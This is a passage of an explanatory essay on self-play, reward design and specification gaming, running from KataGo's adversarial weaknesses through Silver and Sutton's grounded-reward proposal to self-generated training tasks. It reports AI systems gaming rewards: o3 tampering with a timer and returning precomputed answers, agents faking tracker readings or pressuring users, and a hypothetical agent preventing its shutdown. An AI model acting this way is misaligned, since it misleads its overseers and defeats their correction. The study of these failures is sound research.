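The defences did make attacks harder. After the nine rounds, a separately trained adversary won 81% of games when KataGo used 512 simulations per move, but only 4% when it used 4,096. Defending against any one attack took little compute. But each defence failed against slightly different attacks, even though people find the variants about equally easy to handle.

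In one new attack, which did not involve rings, KataGo gave away two stones, apparently predicting that it would capture one back. The rule against repeating positions made the recapture illegal. With this attack, the adversary won 91% of games against the December 2023 version of KataGo running 512 simulations per move. KataGo's network has an input that marks moves this rule forbids, and its search applies the rule exactly. Perhaps the rule matters so rarely that the network had not learned when it would change the result. More search made the attack much less effective, as one would expect for a mistake only a few moves deep.

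Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play missed these weaknesses partly because the AI plays against a copy of itself. If both sides think a ring of stones is safe, neither will try to capture it, and the results of their games will seldom show that they are wrong. The transformer result makes it less likely that KataGo's type of network caused the weaknesses, although a much deeper transformer might do better.

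More recent work has not settled the matter. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, combined the two types of network and cut the original adversary's success rate from 70% to 24%. But their games started from 24 fixed positions, and they did not train a new adversary against the network, which is how earlier defences had been beaten. Their full-size Go networks had also learned from human games, so the result is weak evidence about self-play. In 2026, KataGo's developers released their own transformer network. AI Sensei's *Transformers are here* reports that it makes fewer mistakes in complicated fights, but apparently no one knows yet whether it would withstand a newly trained cyclic adversary.

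KataGo seems to lose these games because it misjudges the position, not because it has the wrong goal. Its losses show that exact rules, a true score and superhuman results on average are not enough to make a program reliable, even in the kind of task where self-play works best. A self-taught program in charge of something more important could make similar mistakes with the same confidence.

### Rules as intended and rules as programmed

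In Go, the programmed rules nearly match the game as players understand it, and dead stones are one of the few places where the two differ. The mismatch is much larger when a program has to simulate the physical world.

OpenAI's *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019) describes agents that learned hide-and-seek by self-play in a simulated space with walls, boxes and ramps. The hiders got +1 when all of them were out of sight and −1 when a seeker could see any of them. The seekers got the opposite. Neither team was rewarded for touching the objects, but after about 25 million episodes the hiders were building shelters out of boxes. After another 75 million, the seekers had learned to climb in using ramps. The hiders responded by locking the ramps in place.

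Then the seekers began to "surf". A seeker climbed onto a box, gripped it, and rode it across the floor to the shelter. This was possible because agents moved by applying a force to their own bodies, and they could do this even when their feet were off the ground. When a seeker on top of a box pushed itself forward, the box moved too. The designers had not intended this, and a person standing on a box could not do it. In other exploits OpenAI reported, some hiders pushed ramps out through the walls, where the seekers could not use them, and some seekers launched themselves into the air by running at a ramp at the right angle to a wall.

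All of these moves were legal by the formal definition. The simulator's code determined which actions were available and what effects they had, and the agents had no access to what its programmers had intended. Calling this cheating would be misleading, because it implies that the agents knew of another set of rules.

These exploits also required far less intelligence than Russell's story does. AlphaGo++ has to understand that it runs on a computer, whereas the seekers only had to stumble on a movement that helped them win, which training then made more common. If a bug in a game's code let some odd sequence of legal moves overwrite the score, self-play could find that sequence in the same way, and the score would no longer be safely outside the program's control. Such a bug is unlikely to last long in Go because the rules are so simple, but a physics simulator has many more places where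 one could go unnoticed.

Engineers can fix flaws like these once they notice them. For instance, some hiders learned to grab a box and run away with it forever, so OpenAI added a penalty for leaving the play area.

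## Writing a reward for tasks outside games

The rules of chess define winning, so AlphaZero's designers did not have to. For most other tasks, somebody has to decide what to reward, and this can go wrong even in a video game. In 2016, OpenAI trained a program on CoastRunners, a boat race in which players also earn points for hitting targets along the course. The researchers wanted the boat to finish the race, but they rewarded it for points. The program found a lagoon where the targets kept reappearing and circled there, hitting them repeatedly while crashing into other boats and catching fire. It never finished the race, but it scored about 20% higher than human players on average.

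Researchers call this specification gaming, or reward hacking, when a program scores well on the objective as written but defeats its intended purpose. The CoastRunners program had not broken anything, and the game counted its points correctly. The designers had assumed that more points meant better racing. That assumption probably holds for people who are trying to race.

More capable programs are more likely to find such gaps. Suppose one plan in 10,000 exploits a flaw in the score and scores higher than every plan that does the task as intended. A program that tries ten plans at random has about a 0.1% chance of finding an exploit. A program that tries 100,000 will almost certainly find one, and training will then make the program use it more often. The same reward can therefore work well for years with weak programs and fail with a stronger one.

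### Four substitutes for the rules of a game

Outside games, designers can base the reward on a proof checker, software tests, measurements of the world, or human approval. Each option defines success less exactly than the one before it.

A proof checker comes closest to a game. AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system, writes proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check whether each step follows logically. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) reports that AlphaProof started with about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians, then generated a hundred million more through reinforcement learning with the checker. In 2024, AlphaProof became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians.

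A program could still exploit a bug in the checker or a wrongly stated theorem. For example, Lean's main mathematical library defines 1/0 as 0 so that every division has an answer. Ordinary mathematics has no number x that satisfies 1/x = 0, but in Lean x = 0 does. If someone asked for a proof that such a number exists, the program could give a valid one, but it wouldn't prove what the person had in mind. The checker also doesn't measure whether a theorem is worth proving, so a program that earned a point per theorem could prove that 1 + 1 = 2, 1 + 2 = 3, and so on forever.

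Software tests are less exact, because they try a program on only some of its possible inputs. A test for a sorting program might supply the list 3, 1, 2 and require the answer 1, 2, 3. A language model could pass by writing code that sorts, or code that recognises the list in the test and prints a stored answer.

In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measured how often models game their scores. It gave programming and AI research tasks to o3, an OpenAI language model trained partly by reinforcement learning. o3 gamed the score in 39 of 128 attempts (30%) on one set of tasks, but in only 8 of 1,087 on another. The rate seems to have been higher on the first set because o3 could read the scoring code there. In one attempt, o3 was asked to make a program run faster. It found the correct answer that the scoring system had already computed,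 returned it, and tampered with the timing so that its program looked fast.

When METR asked o3 afterwards whether the user had wanted this, it answered no ten times out of ten. So a clearer description of the task might not have helped much. METR tested a finished model and did not observe its training, but o3 likely behaved this way because similar tricks had earned reward during training.

Measurements such as profit, exam results or heart rate are less exact still. A reading can be wrong, or it can be right but leave out most of what people care about. Silver and Sutton suggest that an AI scientist trying to limit global warming could receive a reward based on carbon dioxide levels. Such an AI might interfere with the sensors, which would make the readings wrong, or cause a deep recession, which really would reduce emissions. More accurate sensors would prevent the interference but not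 the recession.

Human approval has no exact definition, since it depends on who is judging and what they notice. A system could win approval by flattering the judge, hiding its mistakes, or making a wrong answer sound convincing. But human judges can also notice problems that nobody thought to write a rule against. Anyone watching the CoastRunners boat go round in circles on fire could see that it was not racing. The least exact reward is therefore not always the most dangerous, and it is reasonable to want human judgement somewhere in the design.

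### When a system changes the measurement

Reward tampering means changing the process that produces the reward instead of improving what the reward should measure. The o3 model did this when it interfered with the timer, but the CoastRunners boat did not. *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (Steven Byrnes, 2025) gives a simpler example from Google DeepMind's research. A model that earns points when its code passes tests could replace the tests with a line that always reports success.

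Byrnes, who studies how to give reinforcement-learning systems safe motives, counts this as specification gaming. It is a special case that needs different remedies, because a better definition of success does not help if the system can overwrite the result.

Suppose that an AI fitness coach earns reward for the steps a user takes, as counted by a wearable tracker. It could tamper in at least four places:

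| Where it interferes | Example |
|---|---|
| The tracker | Having someone attach it to a machine that shakes |
| The stored count | Writing a higher number into the database |
| The reward formula | Making each step worth a thousand points |
| The user | Pressing the user to report being satisfied |

Ordinary computer security can protect the database and the formula, for instance by storing them on a machine the coach cannot write to. The tracker and the user are harder to protect. The coach must influence the user to be useful, and any means it has of giving good advice can also be used to pressure or flatter them.

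Tampering is also harder to correct than a wrong forecast like MuZero's, which shows up as a lost game. When a coach tampers successfully, the reward stays high and training reinforces whatever the coach did, so someone outside the training loop has to notice the tampering.

### The proposal for rewards from the world

Silver and Sutton want self-taught systems to move beyond simulators. They argue that AI companies are running out of high-quality human data and that imitation alone cannot take a system far beyond what people already know. AlphaZero could discover new strategies because it learned from its own games. But they also acknowledge that systems like AlphaZero never moved from closed problems with one exact reward to the real world, which has "a plurality of seemingly ill-defined rewards". Language models displaced these systems partly because human text covers so many kinds of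 task.

To combine the strengths of both, they propose "grounded rewards", which come from the consequences of an action. At present, a human expert might judge a language model's cake recipe by reading it. Silver and Sutton call this prejudgement, and they think it limits the system to ideas the expert can appreciate in advance. A grounded reward would come from someone who had eaten the cake. Other grounded rewards could come from an exam result, a company's sales or the strength of a new material.

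No single signal would suit an assistant that has to serve many people with different goals, so Silver and Sutton sketch a way to let the user steer the reward:

1. The user states a goal, such as "improve my fitness".
2. A neural network turns the goal and the available signals into a single number, the reward. For fitness, it might combine heart rate, sleep and steps.
3. The agent learns by trial and error to increase this number.
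4. From time to time, the user reports how satisfied they are, and the reward network changes how it combines the signals so as to increase satisfaction.

They call this bi-level optimisation. In a simple version with three signals s₁, s₂ and s₃, the reward would be

R = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + w₃s₃

where each w is a weight that sets how much a signal counts. At the lower level, the agent changes its behaviour to increase R while the weights stay the same. At the upper level, the weights change to increase F, the user's feedback. The lower level can run constantly and the upper level only now and then, so a little human feedback could guide a great deal of learning.

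A reward that can change gives up the fixed score that made AlphaZero easy to reason about, but Silver and Sutton consider this a safety advantage. They discuss the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment, in which an AI told to make paperclips turns everything on Earth into paperclips. They argue that the reward could change at the first signs of human concern, long before the AI had used up the planet's resources. People similarly revise the targets they set each other after seeing somebody exploit them.

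They do not present this as a complete solution. They write that "there is no guarantee of perfect alignment", and that people have fewer chances to intervene when agents act by themselves for long periods. In a podcast that Byrnes quotes, Silver says he doesn't claim to have the answers and that an enormous amount of research remains to be done.

### Is reward enough?

The proposal draws on *Reward is enough* (2021), in which Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Sutton suggested that intelligence, with all its associated abilities, could emerge from maximising a reward in a sufficiently rich environment. Even a simple goal may require many skills in a complicated world. An agent rewarded only for the number of steps a user walks might have to learn about the weather, the user's working hours, sore knees, and how to persuade people to exercise.

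AlphaZero is consistent with this hypothesis but doesn't really test it. It maximised its reward extremely well but learned only board games, as one would expect if the range of an agent's skills depends on its environment. Nobody has yet shown that a single reward in the real world produces general intelligence, and the gap that Silver and Sutton describe between simulators and reality suggests there was still far to go in 2025.

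If the hypothesis is true, it also makes the choice of reward more worrying. Many different rewards could produce a highly capable agent, but the hypothesis doesn't imply that the agent would use its abilities as people intended. The agent that learned persuasion to get the user walking could use the same skill to get the user to hand over the tracker.

### The tracker on the paint shaker

Byrnes agrees with Silver and Sutton that the most powerful future systems will probably be reinforcement-learning agents, but he thinks nobody knows how to write a safe reward for them. In one of his examples, an agent given the fitness goal takes the user's tracker and attaches it to a paint shaker.

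Suppose the reward is one point for every 1,000 steps and one for every hour of sleep. A user who follows good advice walks 9,000 steps and sleeps seven and a half hours a day, which earns the agent 16.5 points. If the tracker counts two steps a second on the shaker, it records 172,800 steps in a day, which earns the agent about 173 points.

The designers might respond by capping the count at 10,000 steps and eight hours of sleep. The agent could then run the shaker for 83 minutes and leave the tracker still for the rest of the day, which a crude tracker might record as sleep. This would earn the full 18 points and still beat the user who did everything right. If the designers next required a pulse, the agent could put the tracker on a large dog. Byrnes cites a 2016 essay that calls this pattern the "nearest unblocked strategy", because after each repair the system moves to the best exploit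 that remains.

Even a tracker that counted only real steps would not solve the problem. Byrnes imagines an agent that forces the user to exercise without end, on pain of death, and stops anyone from switching it off. This would require a far more powerful agent than the paint shaker does, with far more control over the world than a phone app has. If a fitness coach could only send messages, its best plan might be to give good advice, or it might be to nag.

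In these examples the reward formula stays fixed until the designers repair it, whereas Silver and Sutton propose that feedback change it automatically. This would probably work for the paint shaker, because the user would notice that the tracker was missing and complain, and the reward network would then give less weight to steps.

Byrnes replies that the network can only choose among the rewards it can express. If it can combine a hundred signals in any proportion, but every combination would lead a powerful agent to do something terrible, a clever method of choosing among them doesn't help.

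The conclusion follows if every combination really is that bad, but Byrnes supports this premise only with examples and a challenge. He invites Silver and Sutton to write down a reward for human well-being, and promises to show how a system could game it. He would probably succeed with most formulas that anyone could write today, but that wouldn't prove that every formula can be gamed. The agent's power also matters. A weak agent may be unable to fake ten signals at once, so a reward that combines them may work well in practice, but a much stronger agent could fake all ten.

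### What the agent gains from feedback

Silver and Sutton's sketch doesn't specify how the agent treats the user's feedback, and the risks depend on this. They mention in a footnote that one could view the feedback as the agent's overall objective, with the reward network as a means to it. On that reading, the agent gains whenever the user reports being satisfied. It could get such reports by improving the user's fitness but also, as Byrnes points out, by threatening the user or changing them so that they give more positive signals. Silver's suggestion in the podcast that a system could respond to people's distress and happiness has the same weakness, since sedating people would also reduce their signs of distress.

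Alternatively, the agent might pursue only the current combination of signals, while feedback changes the reward network from outside. The agent would gain nothing directly from satisfying the user. But a complaint could replace its reward with one that was harder to earn, so an agent that looked far enough ahead might have a reason to prevent complaints, or to steer the user towards goals that are easy to score. Whether it would act on that reason depends on what it had learned to pursue, which may differ from the reward.

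Both versions still work against errors that people can see and the agent does not hide. In the paperclip example, the factories would upset people well before the planet ran out of metal. Both versions are weaker against harm that people notice late. For example, an assistant that slowly made its user dependent on it might get excellent feedback for years.

Designers could also reward the agent only for short-term results, such as the user's fitness over the next hour. Byrnes thinks this would give the agent less reason to pursue elaborate schemes, since a plan to seize resources rarely produces benefits within an hour. Google DeepMind researchers have studied a related method called MONA. However, the agent would lose much of its ability to plan over months or years, one of the main benefits Silver and Sutton hope for.

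### Replies to the objection

In September 2025, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Sutton what the reward would be for a general agent that learns continually. Sutton was not responding to Byrnes, but his answer bears on the dispute. "The reward function is arbitrary," he said. He explained that in chess it is winning, for a squirrel it may have to do with nuts, and for animals in general it is avoiding pain and acquiring pleasure. He would also reward the agent for improving its understanding of the environment.

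This is a fair description of reinforcement-learning theory, which covers how to maximise a reward once somebody has supplied one, but not how to identify a safe one. Sutton's extra component could add a risk, because an agent rewarded for understanding its environment might run experiments that the people in it would not welcome.

Byrnes also quotes a talk in which Sutton questioned why people already feel threatened by AIs that "don't even exist yet". Byrnes answers that Silver and Sutton readily predict future agents' abilities by reasoning about the agents' algorithms, so they should be willing to reason about motives in the same way. This seems right. Predictions about motives may be less reliable, but that is a reason to be unsure about the danger rather than to dismiss it.

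A commenter on Byrnes's post replied that reward hacking might hold back dangerous systems as well as safe ones. AlphaZero became superhuman in games whose score it could not hack. If developers used a flawed reward to train an AI to do research, it might learn to write papers that looked good but were wrong. It would then stop getting better at research, and the developers would have to solve reward hacking before they could build anything very powerful.

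Byrnes thinks there is an easy way around this for many commercial tasks. People could reward the AI by pressing a button only once they were sure its plan had worked. If the task was to earn a billion dollars, they could wait until the money was in the bank and they had checked where it came from. An AI that could learn from such rare rewards would become good at making money, and the method would keep working until the AI was capable enough to take control of the button. The reader objected that waiting for people to check everything would give up much of the benefit of automation. Byrnes replied that they would only have to check the final result, just as someone can tell that an umbrella keeps off the rain without knowing how to make one.

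Byrnes's argument is stronger where success eventually becomes obvious, as it does with umbrellas, while the reader's is stronger for work whose flaws stay hidden, such as a long scientific paper. That is not entirely reassuring, because flaws in AI safety research also stay hidden. Byrnes accepts this and notes that experts in the field have disagreed for years about which arguments are sound. A flawed reward could therefore produce systems that are excellent at business but unreliable at safety research.

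Another commenter expected developers' patches for reward hacking to work well enough in every case they tested, then fail in one they hadn't. KataGo's defences failed in much the same way, although the flaw was in its judgement rather than its reward.

Byrnes shows that Silver and Sutton's proposal does not yet solve specification gaming. The proposal moves the weak point from the choice of signals to the user's feedback, which a capable agent could also influence. Byrnes does not show that a safe reward is impossible, and he says a solution probably exists. Silver and Sutton show that a self-taught system does not have to pursue one fixed number regardless of what people say, so the paperclip story is not inevitable. But their correction works only if people notice the problem in time and the agent does not interfere, and they give no method for ensuring either.

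### Ineffable Intelligence

Silver is now trying to build such a system. He left Google DeepMind and founded Ineffable Intelligence, a London company whose stated mission is to create superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*, reports that the company raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a $5 billion valuation. This was Europe's largest ever seed round (a new company's first major investment). Of the six senior people who joined by September, three had worked with Silver on AlphaStar, a DeepMind program that beat top players at the video game StarCraft II.

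The company calls its planned system a superlearner. In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, Sonya Huang and Alfred Lin of Sequoia describe it as an agent that discovers all knowledge through its own experience, from basic motor skills to new science, with "No pre-training" and no imitation. Sequoia was one of the two firms that led the investment, so Huang and Lin have an interest in the company's success. Such a system would go further than AlphaProof or today's language models, which all started from human work.

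A system that learns without human data can still get feedback from people. Silver and Sutton compare such a system to a dog, which learns entirely from experience but lives among people. A superlearner could also meet people and receive rewards from them. Huang and Lin write that it would learn "in a world built to teach it", but they do not explain what its reward would be.

If that world is a simulation, its designers can calculate rewards exactly, much as OpenAI did for hide-and-seek. The superlearner could still exploit bugs in the simulator, but it would have no user to deceive or tracker to move. The harder problems would arise when the company gave it tasks in the real world. Silver and Sutton admit that earlier systems failed to make the move from simulation to reality.

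Outsiders cannot yet check how the company plans to handle this. *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud* (Stanciuc, 2026) described Ineffable as having "grand ambitions and no product" in June 2026, when it chose Google Cloud to supply its computing power. *How Long Will David Silver's Ineffable Intelligence Stay Dark?*, a FutureSearch analysis written after the September hires, reports that the company has published no papers, demonstrations, benchmark results or timeline. FutureSearch's median forecast for a first public result is November 2027, and it thinks games or simulated environments are the most likely subject. FutureSearch also found that the company had advertised for a "Simulated Universes Engineer".

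Silver's investors Huang and Lin do not mention safety in their announcements, but Silver has endorsed the statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. His most detailed public proposal for keeping a self-taught agent in line with what people want seems to be the one he wrote with Sutton before he started the company. Byrnes has asked Silver to publish a specific reward function, in enough detail for others to look for ways to game it.

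## Systems that set their own tasks

Each AlphaZero network learned a single game, so its task was fixed. If a system is meant to learn many skills and people do not choose its tasks, its designers need another way to decide what it should try next.

One early idea was to reward curiosity. The program predicts what it will observe next, and its reward is the size of its prediction error. In a maze, it gets no reward for walking down a corridor it has learned to predict, but a large one for entering an unexplored room. Training therefore pushes the program to explore, although nobody has listed the rooms or said which ones matter.

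This reward can fail when the environment contains random noise. If one room of the maze has a television showing static, the program can never learn to predict the next frame. Its error stays high, so it may get more reward by watching the television than by exploring the rest of the maze. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem. More training doesn't help, because random outcomes can't be predicted any better with practice. For example, if heads counts as 1 and tails as 0, the best forecast for a fair coin is always 0.5, and the squared error is 0.25 on every toss.

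One remedy is to reward the program for getting better at predicting. It then earns nothing for watching static, where its predictions never improve, or for revisiting a familiar corridor, where they are already good. Improvement is hard to measure directly, so some recent systems estimate how much the program could learn from a task based on how often it succeeds.

### Absolute Zero

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, trained language models this way. A single model plays two roles. As the proposer, it writes a short Python program and an input for it. A code executor (ordinary software for running programs) runs the program and records the output. The same model then acts as the solver, which gets part of this information and has to work out the rest. There are three kinds of task:

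- In deduction, the solver sees the program and the input, and predicts the output.
- In abduction, it sees the program and the output, and looks for an input that would produce it. Any input that works is correct.
- In induction, it sees several inputs with their outputs and a short description, and writes a program that fits them. The executor also tests this program on examples that the solver did not see.

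A proposed program counts only if it runs without errors, uses no restricted packages, and gives the same output when the executor runs it twice.

The solver's reward is simple:

r_solve = 1 if the answer is correct, and 0 if it is not

For the proposer's reward, the solver attempts the task several times. If s is the share of attempts that succeed, then

r_propose = 1 − s if s is between 0 and 1, and 0 if s is exactly 0 or 1

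With eight attempts per task, the proposer would earn the following:

| Successes out of 8 | s | Proposer's reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.875 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.125 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 |

A task that the solver always fails earns nothing, and so does one that it always solves, because neither gives it much to learn from. (Zhao and colleagues also subtract points for wrong or badly formatted responses, which teaches the model to keep to the required format.)

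The formula gives the highest reward for a single success in eight attempts, but if the proposer aimed for tasks that hard, the solver would often fail every time and the proposer would earn nothing. If the solver has a chance p of succeeding at each attempt, the proposer's average reward over eight attempts is (1 − p) − (1 − p)⁸. This is highest when p is about 0.26, or roughly one success in four attempts. As the solver improves, old tasks earn the proposer less. The solver might now succeed seven times in eight at a task it used to solve twice, and the proposer's reward for that task would fall from 0.75 to 0.125. To keep its reward high, the proposer then has to write harder tasks, much as AlphaZero's opponent became stronger whenever AlphaZero did.

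The noisy television problem could recur here if the proposer wrote a program that tosses a coin. The solver would guess the output correctly half the time, so the proposer would earn about 0.5 for a task that the solver could learn nothing from. Zhao and colleagues excluded random programs mainly to keep the checking simple, but this also prevents most of the problem. In principle, a program that gives the same output every time could still cause it, by scrambling a number so thoroughly that the solver could only guess whether the result was odd or even.

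### What the model chose and what it did not

After this training, a version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 model specialised for code, with 7 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), averaged 50.4 on coding and mathematics tests, up from 40.2. That was 1.8 points above the best comparable model that had practised on problems collected by people. Its mathematics score rose from 23.9 to 39.1, even though it had practised only on programs.

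Learning to set good tasks accounted for only a small part of the improvement. In a separate experiment with the general version of Qwen2.5, the full method raised the average score from 39.8 to 46.8. When Zhao and colleagues trained the model only to solve tasks, and prompted it for new ones, the score still reached 45.4. Most of the benefit apparently came from practising on a large supply of tasks with reliable answers.

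The model that Zhao and colleagues trained wrote its own programs and chose the inputs. They describe its tasks and goals as "entirely self-generated", but people wrote the instructions, which ask for a difficult and creative program "meant to be an I.Q. test". People also chose the three kinds of task, the restrictions and both reward formulas.

The "zero data" in the paper's subtitle refers only to the self-play stage. Unlike AlphaZero, these models had already learned from human text and code. Larger models gained more from self-play. The coding models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters improved by 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points, which suggests that the method builds on what a model has already learned.

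The model also didn't decide which answers were correct, because the executor computed them. In one induction task, the hidden program sorted a list, multiplied the first number by the length of the list, the second by one less, and so on, and added up the results. For the list 1, 2, 2, 3, this gives 1×4 + 2×3 + 2×2 + 3×1 = 17. The solver wrote a correct program but made arithmetic mistakes along the way, and concluded that the supplied answers were probably wrong and that this one should have been 13. If the model had set the answers itself, it might have recorded 13 as correct.

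The same example shows a limit of the executor, which checks results but not the reasoning that led to them. The solver's program was right, so the solver would earn full reward despite the errors in its reasoning.

### Letting the model write the checker

Later systems leave more of the checking to the model. In *SPADE*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write whole practice environments, such as a word-guessing game. Each environment is a program containing the rules, the reward function and the code that checks whether the solver has succeeded. Python still runs the program exactly as written, but the model's code defines what counts as success. If that code is faulty, the solver can earn reward for the wrong thing.

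The model also writes a hint for each environment. Its reward as the designer is the solver's average reward with the hint minus the average without it. If the solver averages 0.9 with the hint and 0.3 without, the designer receives 0.6. The designer receives nothing for an impossible or trivial environment because the hint makes no difference to the solver's reward. However, an environment that requires a random password could give the designer the maximum reward of 1 if the hint reveals the password, even though the solver would learn nothing useful.

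Liu and colleagues include measures against such reward hacking and base the environments on documents sampled from a large collection of text. Across eight separate tests, their largest model, with 30 billion parameters, scored an average of 5.3 points higher than the strongest alternative trained on fixed environments. The designer had no control over those tests, so the solver must have learned something of general use from the designer's environments, even if some of them were unsound.

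### When the majority is wrong

*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu et al., 2025) uses no executor. It starts with two copies of one language model. One copy, the challenger, learns to write questions that are difficult for the other, the solver. The solver answers each question many times, and the method treats its most common answer as correct.

Suppose the question is a familiar puzzle: a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball, so how much is the ball? The tempting answer is 10 cents. The right answer is 5 cents, because the bat then costs $1.05. If the solver makes 100 attempts, the rewards might look like this:

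| Answer | Attempts | Reward from a majority vote | Reward from a correct checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cents (wrong) | 45 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 cents (right) | 40 | 0 | 1 |
| Other answers | 15 | 0 | 0 |

Training compares each attempt's reward with the average, which is 0.45 under the vote. Attempts that answered "10 cents" scored above average, so they become more likely, and attempts that answered "5 cents" become less likely. If the wrong answer's share rose to 55% and the others shrank in proportion, the right answer would fall to 33%. The wrong answer's lead would grow from 5 percentage points to 22 in one round, making it more likely to win the next vote.

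More votes would make this worse, because a larger vote measures more accurately what the model tends to answer, and here it tends to answer wrongly. The right answer would still get the most votes by luck more than a third of the time with ten attempts, but only about 4% of the time with a thousand.

The same process helps on questions where the model's most common answer is already right, because the model learns to give that answer more reliably. Its average score can therefore rise while some of its mistakes become more entrenched. Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026) warn of this effect in *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, and add that self-training can keep fluent, confident errors while discarding correct answers that the model was less sure of.

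One response is to bring back a little human data. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) calls R-Zero "ungrounded", in contrast to Absolute Zero, whose executor grounds it. The paper's own method shows the challenger a few human-written examples and mixes human questions into the solver's practice. Another response is to use an outside source of facts. In *Dr. Zero* (2026), a model writes questions together with their answers, and the solver has to find the answers with a search engine.

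### Scoring without a right answer

A vote cannot score essays, because it needs answers that can match exactly and no two of the solver's essays would be the same. *J-Zero* (2026) therefore adds a third role, a judge, to the challenger and the solver. Self-rewarding language models, which appeared in 2024, are simpler because the same model writes the answers, scores them and trains on those scores. If such a model overrates long answers, it will learn to write more of them. Zhao and colleagues argue that model-based scoring is the main bottleneck for methods like this, because it is unreliable for reasoning.

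*G-Zero* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tries to avoid both votes and judges. One model writes a question and a hint, and another answers the question once with the hint and once without it. The second model is then trained to prefer the answer it gave with the hint, in the hope that it will eventually answer as well without one.

To find useful hints, the method measures how much each one changes the second model's view of its original answer:

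δ = average over the words of the original answer of (log probability without the hint − log probability with the hint)

If the hint makes no difference, δ is 0. If it halves the probability of every word, δ is log 2, or about 0.69. The first model's reward is δ, minus penalties for long hints and repeated questions.

But δ measures how much the answer changes, and an answer can change for the worse. Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Australia and correctly answers "Canberra". A hint to think of the country's largest city might change this to "Sydney". That hint would get a high δ, and training on the pair would teach the model to prefer "Sydney". The method keeps only the half of the pairs with the lowest δ, which removes the largest changes, but it doesn't check whether the remaining ones are improvements.

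Huang and colleagues prove that an idealised version of G-Zero gets close to the best possible model. However, the proof assumes that the answer with the hint is usually the better one, which is what an outside checker would have tested. Their experiments are more reassuring. One reported gain was 5.21 points on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition with known answers. The AIME has only 30 problems, so this is between one and two more correct answers on average, but it suggests that the hints helped more often than not.

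### How easily AI judges are misled

Yu and colleagues measured how well AI judges resist superficial features. They collected 150 cases in which a judge might prefer the worse answer because of its length, formatting or confident tone, with 50 cases for each feature. They then tested nine models, first without guidance and then with a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer.

| Judge | Average accuracy without a rubric | Average accuracy with a rubric |
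|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 36% | 75% |
| GPT-4o mini | 37% | 64% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 50% | 84% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 52% | 80% |
| GPT-5.1 | 54% | 75% |

Without a rubric, none of the nine judges scored much above 50%, which is about what picking between two answers at random would score. Some did clearly worse, which means the misleading features were swaying them. DeepSeek-V3.2 chose the better answer in only 28% of the formatting cases.

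Yu and colleagues picked cases that were likely to mislead AI judges, so these figures do not show how often the judges are wrong in general. The nine models also did not include the strongest ones of late 2026, which might do better. But training rewards a model for finding whatever its judge overrates, so hard cases matter more in training than in ordinary use. A judge that is right about 99% of typical answers might still teach a model to add unnecessary headings to everything it writes.

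Rubrics helped every judge, but the best judge still got 16% of the cases wrong. Rubrics also bring back some human supervision, because somebody has to write the rubric or decide to trust one written by a model.

### The "uh-oh moment"

A system that sets its own tasks can learn wrong answers from an unreliable judge. More alarmingly, it might also develop hostile aims. The standard example is a passage in Absolute Zero, for which Zhao and colleagues also trained Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. At step 132 of training, while planning a new puzzle, the model wrote that the aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". Zhao and colleagues called this an "uh-oh moment", reported that the model occasionally produced other worrying passages, and concluded that such training still needs oversight.

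The context makes the passage less alarming. The prompt called for a puzzle that would be hard for a test subject, and the model's reward was higher when the solver usually failed, so the word "outsmart" fits the task. Just before this passage, the model wrote that it should design an "absolutely ludicrous and convoluted" function that would keep other models and its peers guessing. The text reads like the boasting of a puzzle-setter, a style that Llama could have learned from human writing. The instructions don't explain the remark about less intelligent humans, but the plan was only to write a confusing Python function.

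The passage does show a weakness in the training. The reward depended only on the puzzle and the answers, so nothing discouraged strange reasoning. If a boastful plan happened to come before a good puzzle, training would have made both more likely.

One could test whether self-play caused the boasting by giving the original Llama and the trained model the same instructions a few thousand times and comparing how often similar passages appear. A single quotation is not enough to tell. Yu and colleagues cite the same passage as an example of unsafe reasoning that self-play might amplify, but citing it again adds no evidence that self-play does so.

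### Safety scores before and after self-training

Better evidence comes from measurements of the same models before and after training. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) define "misevolution" as self-improvement that leads to unintended and harmful behaviour. Among other systems, they tested four Qwen models that had gone through Absolute Zero training. Three of the tests measure how often a model responds safely to harmful requests. The fourth, RedCode-Gen, which they ran only on the coding models, measures how often a model refuses to write malicious software.

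| Model | HarmBench | HEx-PHI | SALAD-Bench | RedCode-Gen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General, 7B | 64.0% → 59.5% | 59.0% → 56.3% | 75.4% → 69.2% | not tested |
| General, 14B | 64.8% → 57.0% | 70.3% → 58.7% | 78.2% → 70.8% | not tested |
| Coding, 7B | 70.5% → 63.5% | 70.0% → 59.3% | 82.1% → 72.7% | 31.3% → 0.6% |
| Coding, 14B | 66.5% → 60.8% | 55.3% → 45.0% | 73.4% → 67.7% | 32.5% → 5.0% |

All fourteen scores fell, which is unlikely to have happened by chance. Some individual drops could be chance, such as the smaller general model's 18 fewer safe responses out of 400 on HarmBench, but that is less likely on SALAD-Bench, which has more than 21,000 requests. When Shao and colleagues repeated the training and tested the models every ten steps, safety declined gradually over the run.

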